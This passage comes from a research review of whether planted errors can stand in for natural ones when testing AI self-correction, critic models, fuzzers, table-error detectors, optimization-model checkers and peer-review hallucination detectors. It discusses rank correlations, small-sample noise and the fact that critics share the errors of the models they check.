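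Nobody seems to have repeated Wu and colleagues' experiment, or replied to it directly in 2026, but several groups now train models on their own errors. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cuts off a model's solution after a mistake and trains only on a continuation that recovers from it. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) trains models that fill in text in any order, and its training data include wrong words that the model chose with high confidence. For models that use software tools, *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) warns that a fixed collection of errors goes out of date as the model learns, so it generates errors during training.

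Training a model on its own errors doesn't guarantee that it will learn to recover from them. In a small trial, Qiu and Agarwal (2026, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*) trained two sizes of Qwen3 on checked corrections. The models learned to predict the corrections, but no training variant made them better at recovering from an error when they continued a solution on their own.

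A model can also learn to announce corrections without learning to make good ones. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples in which a model drifts off topic and then corrects itself. As in Wu and colleagues' study, training skipped the off-topic text. The fine-tuned model restarted its answers more often, but its second attempts were no more successful.

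### Errors that the critic shares

The fall in Wu and colleagues' study may have another explanation. When a model checks its own errors, it may repeat the mistakes that caused them. A planted error usually falls on a step that the model can do, so when it checks that step it gets a different result. On this view, how well a planted error stands in for a natural one depends on which critic reads it.

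Wu and colleagues' results on correction fit this explanation. When a model recognised an error but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step. However, they also report that Qwen2.5 repeated the original error in only 25% of the multiplications it failed to correct. This is hard to reconcile with the first result, because Qwen2.5 had recognised the error in more than half of those cases. Recognition fits the explanation less well, since a model that treats a wrong result as correct should not flag it as a mistake. The model may have learned to output a phrase admitting a mistake where errors are common, without checking the calculation.

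Better evidence comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which six models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The researchers adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how easily each model's errors are accepted. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. A model that would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

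Seeing the wrong answer wasn't the main cause. When Jin and colleagues hid it and had the model answer the question again, its new answer matched the original error 79% of the time.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

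Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, allows a rough comparison of three sources of error. Each model saw a wrong solution in the user's message and had to reach the right answer:

| Model | Errors planted by GPT-4.1 | Another model's natural errors | The model's own natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 18.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 57.6% | 12.5% |

For Qwen2.5, most of the drop is between another model's errors and its own. For Llama, most of the drop is between planted and natural errors, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The three sets contain different problems, and the last one includes only problems that the model had failed, so the numbers are consistent with both explanations.

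Tsui's main finding is that 14 models, when planted errors appeared in their own answers instead of the user's message, failed to fix an average of 64.5% of the errors they could otherwise have fixed. This can't explain the gap in Wu and colleagues' study, which put both planted and natural errors in the model's own answer.

Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain this either. Qiu and Agarwal gave models a correct worked solution and asked whether a partial solution was right so far. The models flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the partial solutions that contained an error, and the two larger models flagged fewer than they did without the worked solution. Some of these misses were answers the researchers' program couldn't read. Yet in another test, attempts recovered from an error 22.5 to 26 percentage points more often with the worked solution than without it. The models could use the right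 answer to continue correctly without noticing what was wrong.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, studied problems that a model solved in some attempts but not others. Four models reported an average confidence of 95.3% to 99.9% in the step where they made their first error. When Theron changed the stated confidence to 10%, the models reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when it was 95%. They could therefore fix some errors they hadn't noticed. But adding doubt to correct steps lowered the success rate by up to 22.8 points.

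If critics share the errors of the model they check, planted errors also make repeated checking look too effective. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives an example in which half of a model's answers are wrong and each check misses 30% of the errors. If the checks are independent, only 0.24% of the answers that pass five checks are wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks of the same wrong answer, 4.7% are wrong. Han argues that researchers must estimate this correlation from the generating model's own errors, because other errors may not include the ones that fool the critic every time.

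### An experiment to separate the explanations

Natural errors could be hard for every critic to catch, or only for the critic that would have made them. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A checking model can miss errors because it shares the weaknesses of the model it checks, or because a stronger model's errors are subtle enough to fool even an unrelated checker.

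Multiplication allows a clean test, because researchers can change a single number and keep the rest of the solution, as in a substitution design. They would first find sums that the critic gets wrong by itself. For each one, they would show the critic four versions of the step:

1. The correct result, to measure false alarms.
2. The critic's own wrong result.
3. A different wrong result that another model produced in the same sum.
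4. A planted result that differs from both.

The two explanations predict different responses to the wrong results:

| Wrong result | If the critic has learned only what planted errors look like | If the critic repeats its own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's own | Missed | Missed |
| Another model's | Missed | Recognised, but replaced with the critic's own wrong result |
| Planted | Recognised and corrected | Recognised, but replaced with the critic's own wrong result |

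The third version is the most informative because its error is natural and the critic doesn't share it. Researchers should also repeat the test on sums that the critic gets right. On those sums, the critic should still miss the other model's errors if it has learned only what planted errors look like, but should correct them if the problem is its own mistakes.

Wu and colleagues' models would suit this experiment. Before training on planted errors, Llama-3.2 solved only 2% of the multiplications, so it would provide many wrong results to compare with the other two models'. Jin and colleagues have already done part of the experiment by having models judge each other's natural errors, but they didn't include planted errors or train their critics on them.

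## Fuzzers, table checkers and hallucination detectors: whether scores and rankings carry over

Planted errors that are far too easy can still be used to choose between critics if the critics rank in the same order on them as on natural errors. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) likewise requires, at a minimum, that face recognition systems rank in the same order on generated faces as on real ones.

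### Measuring how well two rankings agree

A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. Two versions are common.

*Spearman's correlation* uses the difference *d* between a critic's two ranks. For *n* critics without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

*Kendall's correlation* uses every possible pair of critics. A pair agrees if the same critic does better on both sets, and disagrees if the order is reversed:

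τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Here is an example with five critics and invented scores:

| Critic | Planted errors caught | Natural errors caught | Planted rank | Natural rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 55% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 80% | 60% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 75% | 35% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 60% | 20% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Of the ten pairs, only two (A and B, A and C) are in a different order on the two sets, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Kendall's τ is easier to interpret, because a value of 0.60 means that two critics picked at random have an 80% chance of being in the same order on both sets.

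The planted scores are 32 percentage points too high on average, but this doesn't affect either correlation. A fairly high correlation doesn't guarantee the right choice. A team that relied on the planted errors would pick A, which catches 55% of natural errors, even though B catches 70%.

*SPBench* (2026), a benchmark for processing seismic recordings, ranks the same methods on synthetic and field data, and the agreement between the two rankings varies by task. Kendall's correlation was 0.73 for removing random noise, 0.49 for interpolation and 0.38 for suppressing ground roll, a kind of surface wave. The best method for random noise was the same on both kinds of data, but the top three for interpolation changed completely. Whether the best method stays the same is therefore worth reporting alongside the correlation.

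### Few critics, small samples and tied scores

Three critics can be ranked in six orders, so two unrelated rankings of them agree perfectly one time in six. With five critics, two unrelated rankings still have a correlation as high as the one in the example about 12% of the time. The mutation studies could draw thousands of random test sets, but a comparison of AI critics rarely includes more than a handful of critics.

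Noise in the scores pulls the correlation toward zero. If one critic's true catch rate is 65% and another's is 60%, and their hits and misses are independent, the weaker critic will score higher on a set of 100 errors about 23% of the time. If the true rates are the same for planted and natural errors and each set has 100, the two sets will rank the critics differently about 36% of the time. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the sets are small. Researchers can check this by splitting the natural errors into two halves and correlating the critics' ranks on them. If the ranks differ between the halves, there is little reason to expect the ranks on planted errors to match those on natural errors.

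Detectors are hard to rank when their scores are all near 0% or all near 100%. In the hardware study, at least six of the twelve reviewers missed no mutants, so those six could not be ranked by their mutant scores. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) describes a milder case, in which GPT-4.1 mini wrote test questions that were too easy. The tested models scored nearly the same and their order was odd, although Spearman's correlation with the human-written test was still 0.753.

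### Eight fuzzers and fifty natural bugs

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and records which ones make it crash. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets with planted bugs, using 733,000 CPU-hours. A tool called LAVA planted most of the bugs. It finds input bytes that have little effect on the program, then adds code that corrupts the program's memory if those bytes equal a secret number.

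Three of the targets also contained at least 50 publicly reported natural bugs, all mistakes by human programmers. The eight fuzzers triggered thousands of planted bugs but none of the natural ones, so there is no ranking on natural bugs to compare with the ranking on planted bugs.

Bundt and colleagues conclude that planted bugs are much easier to find, but the fuzzers' failure to find any natural bugs is poor evidence for this by itself. Most of the natural bugs needed a memory checker that was switched off during the experiments. The 17 in the network tool tcpdump needed different command-line options, so no input could have reached them. With the right setup, the fuzzers might have found some of these bugs and could then have been ranked.

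The location of the bugs is better evidence. In the three programs with known natural bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers usually reached within an hour. Two natural bugs in the program `file` could be detected without a memory checker, but a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside that easily reached code to reach them. The known bugs in the database SQLite were even further away. Inputs that trigger them run 10,454 blocks of code, and no fuzzer reached 3,507 of those. Improved versions of two fuzzers later found three of the four known bugs in `file`, though neither found more than one in a 24-hour run.

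The ranking on planted bugs also depends heavily on how LAVA plants them. The fuzzer QSYM found the most bugs on 10 of the 16 targets from a bug-finding competition. It can work out which input would satisfy a condition in the code, such as matching one of LAVA's secret numbers. Another fuzzer, AFL, found 15 of 861 planted bugs on its own and 655 when given a list of constants extracted from the program, which includes many of the secret numbers. Natural bugs usually depend on more complicated calculations from several parts of the input, so the list probably wouldn't help as much with them. AFL could therefore move from near the bottom of a ranking on planted bugs to near the top because of one setting, without becoming much better at finding natural bugs.

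LAVA's developers and users have tried to make the bugs harder to find. In one newer version, three input values must jointly satisfy an equation. Several fuzzers got around this by setting two of the values to 0 or 1, which reduced the equation to a single comparison again.

### Three detectors on four data tables

In one comparison on data tables, the detectors do find natural errors. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, built an injector called TableEG by training a language model on labelled errors from 12 real datasets, on subjects such as flights, beers and companies. The errors are missing values, outliers, badly formatted entries and broken rules, such as two records that contradict each other. They come from people and from merging databases, so the results don't directly apply to AI models' mistakes.

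Liu and colleagues compared TableEG with GPT-3.5 and with BART, a rule-based injector unrelated to the summarizer of that name. They used three measures of similarity to real errors:

- **Kind of change.** The measure represents the correct and wrong values as vectors and takes the difference between them. It then finds the most similar change among the 20 nearest real errors. TableEG's errors averaged 78%, GPT-3.5's 50% and BART's 49%.
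- **Columns affected.** For each column, the smaller of its shares of real and planted errors is divided by the larger, and the results are averaged. TableEG scored 82% on the flight data and 40% on the beer data. The best other injector scored 45% and 16%.
- **Mix of error types.** The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another distance between two sets of frequencies, put the three injectors in the same order as the column measure on both datasets.

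The 78% is probably biased in TableEG's favor, because the vectors come from TableEG's own internal activity. The measure also depends only on whether each planted error resembles a real one, so an injector that made the same realistic mistake every time would score well, even if it never produced most kinds of real error.

Liu and colleagues then ran three error detectors on four datasets, once with TableEG's errors and once with the real ones. They report that performance on the two was closely aligned. The main score was F1, weighted by error type:

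| Dataset | Raha: planted / real | Holistic: planted / real | Horizon: planted / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Movies | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Companies | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.31 / 0.25 |
| Marketing | 0.59 / 0.36 | did not finish | 0.06 / 0.08 |

Raha's score of 0.81 on real flight errors must be a mistake, since its precision of 0.90 and catch rate of 0.94 imply a score of at least 0.84. Correcting it wouldn't change the ranking.

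The detectors rank the same on TableEG's planted errors as on real errors in all four datasets. This agreement is not very impressive, because Raha, which uses machine learning, is far ahead on every dataset and almost any injector might have shown this. The comparison between Holistic and Horizon is more informative. Holistic does better on flights and movies and Horizon does better on companies, and TableEG's errors reproduce all three results, though guessing would also get all three right one time in eight.

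The scores differ by 0.07 on average, but some differ by much more. Horizon caught 83% of the planted company errors and 36% of the real ones. The ranking also depends on the measure. On companies, Horizon's precision was 0.20 with both kinds of error, while Holistic's was 0.06 with planted errors and 0.45 with real ones. Someone who cared most about avoiding false alarms would therefore choose Horizon based on the planted errors, even though Holistic was more precise on the real ones.

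TableEG learned from all four datasets, so the comparison shows that an injector can preserve the ranking of detectors on tables whose real errors people have already labelled. Planted errors would be more useful for tables without such labels. Liu and colleagues tested TableEG on two datasets it had not learned from, but they report only the first similarity measure for those. They also don't report how the detectors ranked on errors planted by BART or GPT-3.5, which would show whether the extra realism was needed to preserve the ranking.

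### Errors in optimization models

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used natural errors made by AI models. The task is to turn a word problem, such as how many trucks a company should send on each route, into a mathematical model and then into code that solves it. A typical error is to write "at most two" where the problem says "exactly two". The answer can still be right by luck, so experts checked the mathematical model and the code as well as the result.

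Li and colleagues began with 484 problems for which the experts had confirmed a correct solution. They made three test sets from them:

- The 484 correct solutions, to measure false alarms.
- 1,266 altered solutions, each with one planted error. The team listed 83 types of error but found no clean way to plant 25 of them in these problems.
- 6,292 solutions that 13 language models wrote for the same problems, with experts' labels for any errors.

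The planted and natural sets use the same problems, which removes one common difference between such sets. The experts read every model-written solution, so the choice of natural errors did not depend on an automatic detector.

The main comparison has only two detectors. One asks a language model to check everything in a single prompt. The other, OptArgus, has a coordinator that chooses among four specialists, followed by a step that ranks their findings and drops weak ones. OptArgus did better on both planted and natural errors, but with two detectors, the rankings would match half the time by chance.

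Li and colleagues also tested altered versions of OptArgus, which allows a comparison of five detectors. For planted errors, the score is how often a detector's first finding names the right one of four broad categories: the goal, the variables, the constraints or the code. For natural errors, it is the F1 score over those categories, either pooled, so that common categories count more, or averaged with equal weight:

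| Detector | Planted: right category first | Natural: pooled F1 | Natural: averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptArgus, every specialist on every case | 78.8% | 0.484 | 0.499 |
| OptArgus | 76.7% | 0.486 | 0.512 |
| Single prompt | 72.3% | 0.379 | 0.382 |
| OptArgus, no second chance to call a specialist | 67.2% | 0.449 | 0.469 |
| OptArgus, no final ranking step | 63.6% | 0.477 | 0.513 |

With the pooled score, Spearman's correlation between the planted and natural rankings is 0.5 and Kendall's is 0.2. With the averaged score, both are −0.2. Some of the change comes from near-ties. For example, the version without the final ranking step has the highest averaged score by 0.001.

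A much larger reversal involves the two weakest versions of OptArgus. The single prompt beats them by 5 and 9 percentage points on planted errors but trails them by 0.07 and 0.10 in pooled F1 on natural errors. A team with only the planted set would conclude that these versions were worse than a single prompt.

The errors may not have caused the reversal, because the two scores measure different things, as they did for OpenAI's critics on inserted and detected bugs. Without its final ranking step, OptArgus reports an average of 2.6 findings per planted case instead of 1.2. The right finding is then less likely to come first, which lowers the planted score, but its position in the list doesn't affect F1. Scoring both sets by F1 would show how much of the reversal remains.

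The mix of errors differs too. Variable errors make up 28% of the planted set and 46% of the natural category labels, while errors in the goal make up 21% and 4%, respectively. The total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.21. The single prompt is especially weak on natural variable errors, where its F1 is 0.328 and OptArgus's is 0.495, so a planted set with too few variable errors makes the single prompt look better.

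The choice of detectors also affects the correlation. The table leaves out a version of OptArgus without specially tuned instructions for the specialists, which came last on planted errors at 56.9%. If it were also last in pooled F1, adding it would raise Spearman's correlation from 0.5 to 0.71. Any very weak detector would have a similar effect, even though the planted errors would be no better at telling the good detectors apart. Most of these five detectors are versions of one system, so they provide less evidence than five unrelated detectors would.

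When Li and colleagues replaced the underlying language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with Qwen3-Max-Preview, OptArgus again beat the single prompt on both planted and natural errors. It led by 1.2 percentage points on planted errors, which is small enough to be chance, and by 0.095 in pooled F1 on natural ones. The planted-error scores therefore ranked the two methods correctly but gave almost no indication of how much better OptArgus was on natural errors.

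Even these natural errors come from only certain models. Belikova and Rykov note that the rate and form of natural errors may vary substantially between models, and here one small model, Qwen3-4B, produced 419 of the 2,084 faulty solutions. Li and colleagues left out stronger models such as GPT-5.4 because those models would have made too few errors on these problems.

### Twenty mistakes in peer reviews

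*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors to find false statements about a paper in its peer reviews, such as a wrong number or a complaint that an experiment is missing when the paper includes it. The training data were reviews from two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, in which a language model, Qwen3-32B, had planted such errors.

To find natural errors, two experts compared 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output. They found mistakes in 20 reviews (1.7%), all written by people rather than AI. A version of Qwen3-32B trained only on planted errors from ICLR flagged all 20, but it also flagged 252 of the other 1,141 reviews, a false alarm rate of 22.1%.

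A detector that catches all 20 errors could still miss one mistake in six on average. If its true catch rate is *p*, its chance of catching all 20 is *p*²⁰. This falls to 2.5%, the usual cutoff for one end of a 95% interval, when *p* = 0.025^(1/20) = 0.83. To show a catch rate above 95% in the same way, the detector would have to catch 72 out of 72. At the rate of mistakes found here, experts would need to read about 4,200 reviews to collect that many.

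Qwen3-32B caught 19 mistakes before training on planted errors and 20 after. Training reduced false alarms more clearly, from 337 to 252, but only 7% of the reviews that the trained detector flagged had a known mistake. Claude Opus 4.7, without special training, caught 17 with 3 false alarms. The 95% interval for its catch rate is 62% to 97%, so its true rate could be as high as the trained detector's.

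The counts of catches and false alarms both depend on which mistakes the experts found. A detector gets credit for flagging a review that contains a mistake, even if it pointed to the wrong sentence. If it finds a mistake the experts missed, that counts as a false alarm.

Lin and colleagues also tested the trained Qwen3-32B on errors planted by two other language models, and its F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. They take this as evidence that the model doesn't rely on traces left by one injector. However, all three injectors followed the same list of error types and the same procedure, so the result is little evidence about natural errors. In *HalluGen* (2025), a detector of false details in restored images did worse on natural errors, with an AUC of 0.73 on the real output of restoration models, compared with 0.91 and 0.77 on two kinds of planted flaw. That comparison covers only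 one detector, so it can't show whether rankings carry over.

Four of the peer-review detectors have scores on both planted and natural errors from NeurIPS. The planted false alarm rates below follow from the published precision and catch rates, assuming that half of the reviews had a planted error, which fits the published accuracy:

| Detector | Planted errors caught | False alarms, planted test | Natural errors caught | False alarms, natural test |
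|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 82% | 20 of 20 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 87% | 11% | 16 of 20 | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 85% | 13% | 20 of 20 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 61% | 36% | 19 of 20 | 30% |

The trained Qwen2.5-7B has the best F1 on planted errors, 0.88, but caught the fewest natural errors, 16 of 20. The trained Qwen3-32B caught all 20. Twenty errors are too few to establish that the smaller model is worse. By McNemar's test, two equally good detectors that differed on four errors would produce a split this uneven one time in eight.

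The false alarm rates are a reason to doubt the whole comparison. Both tests measure them on human-written NeurIPS reviews with no planted or known error, so the rates should be similar. But the rate for GPT-OSS-120B fell from 82% to 33%, while the rates for the two trained detectors roughly doubled. Something other than the errors must have changed. One known difference is that Lin and colleagues planted errors only in reviews that agreed with the paper's final assessment, whereas the natural test did not filter reviews this way.
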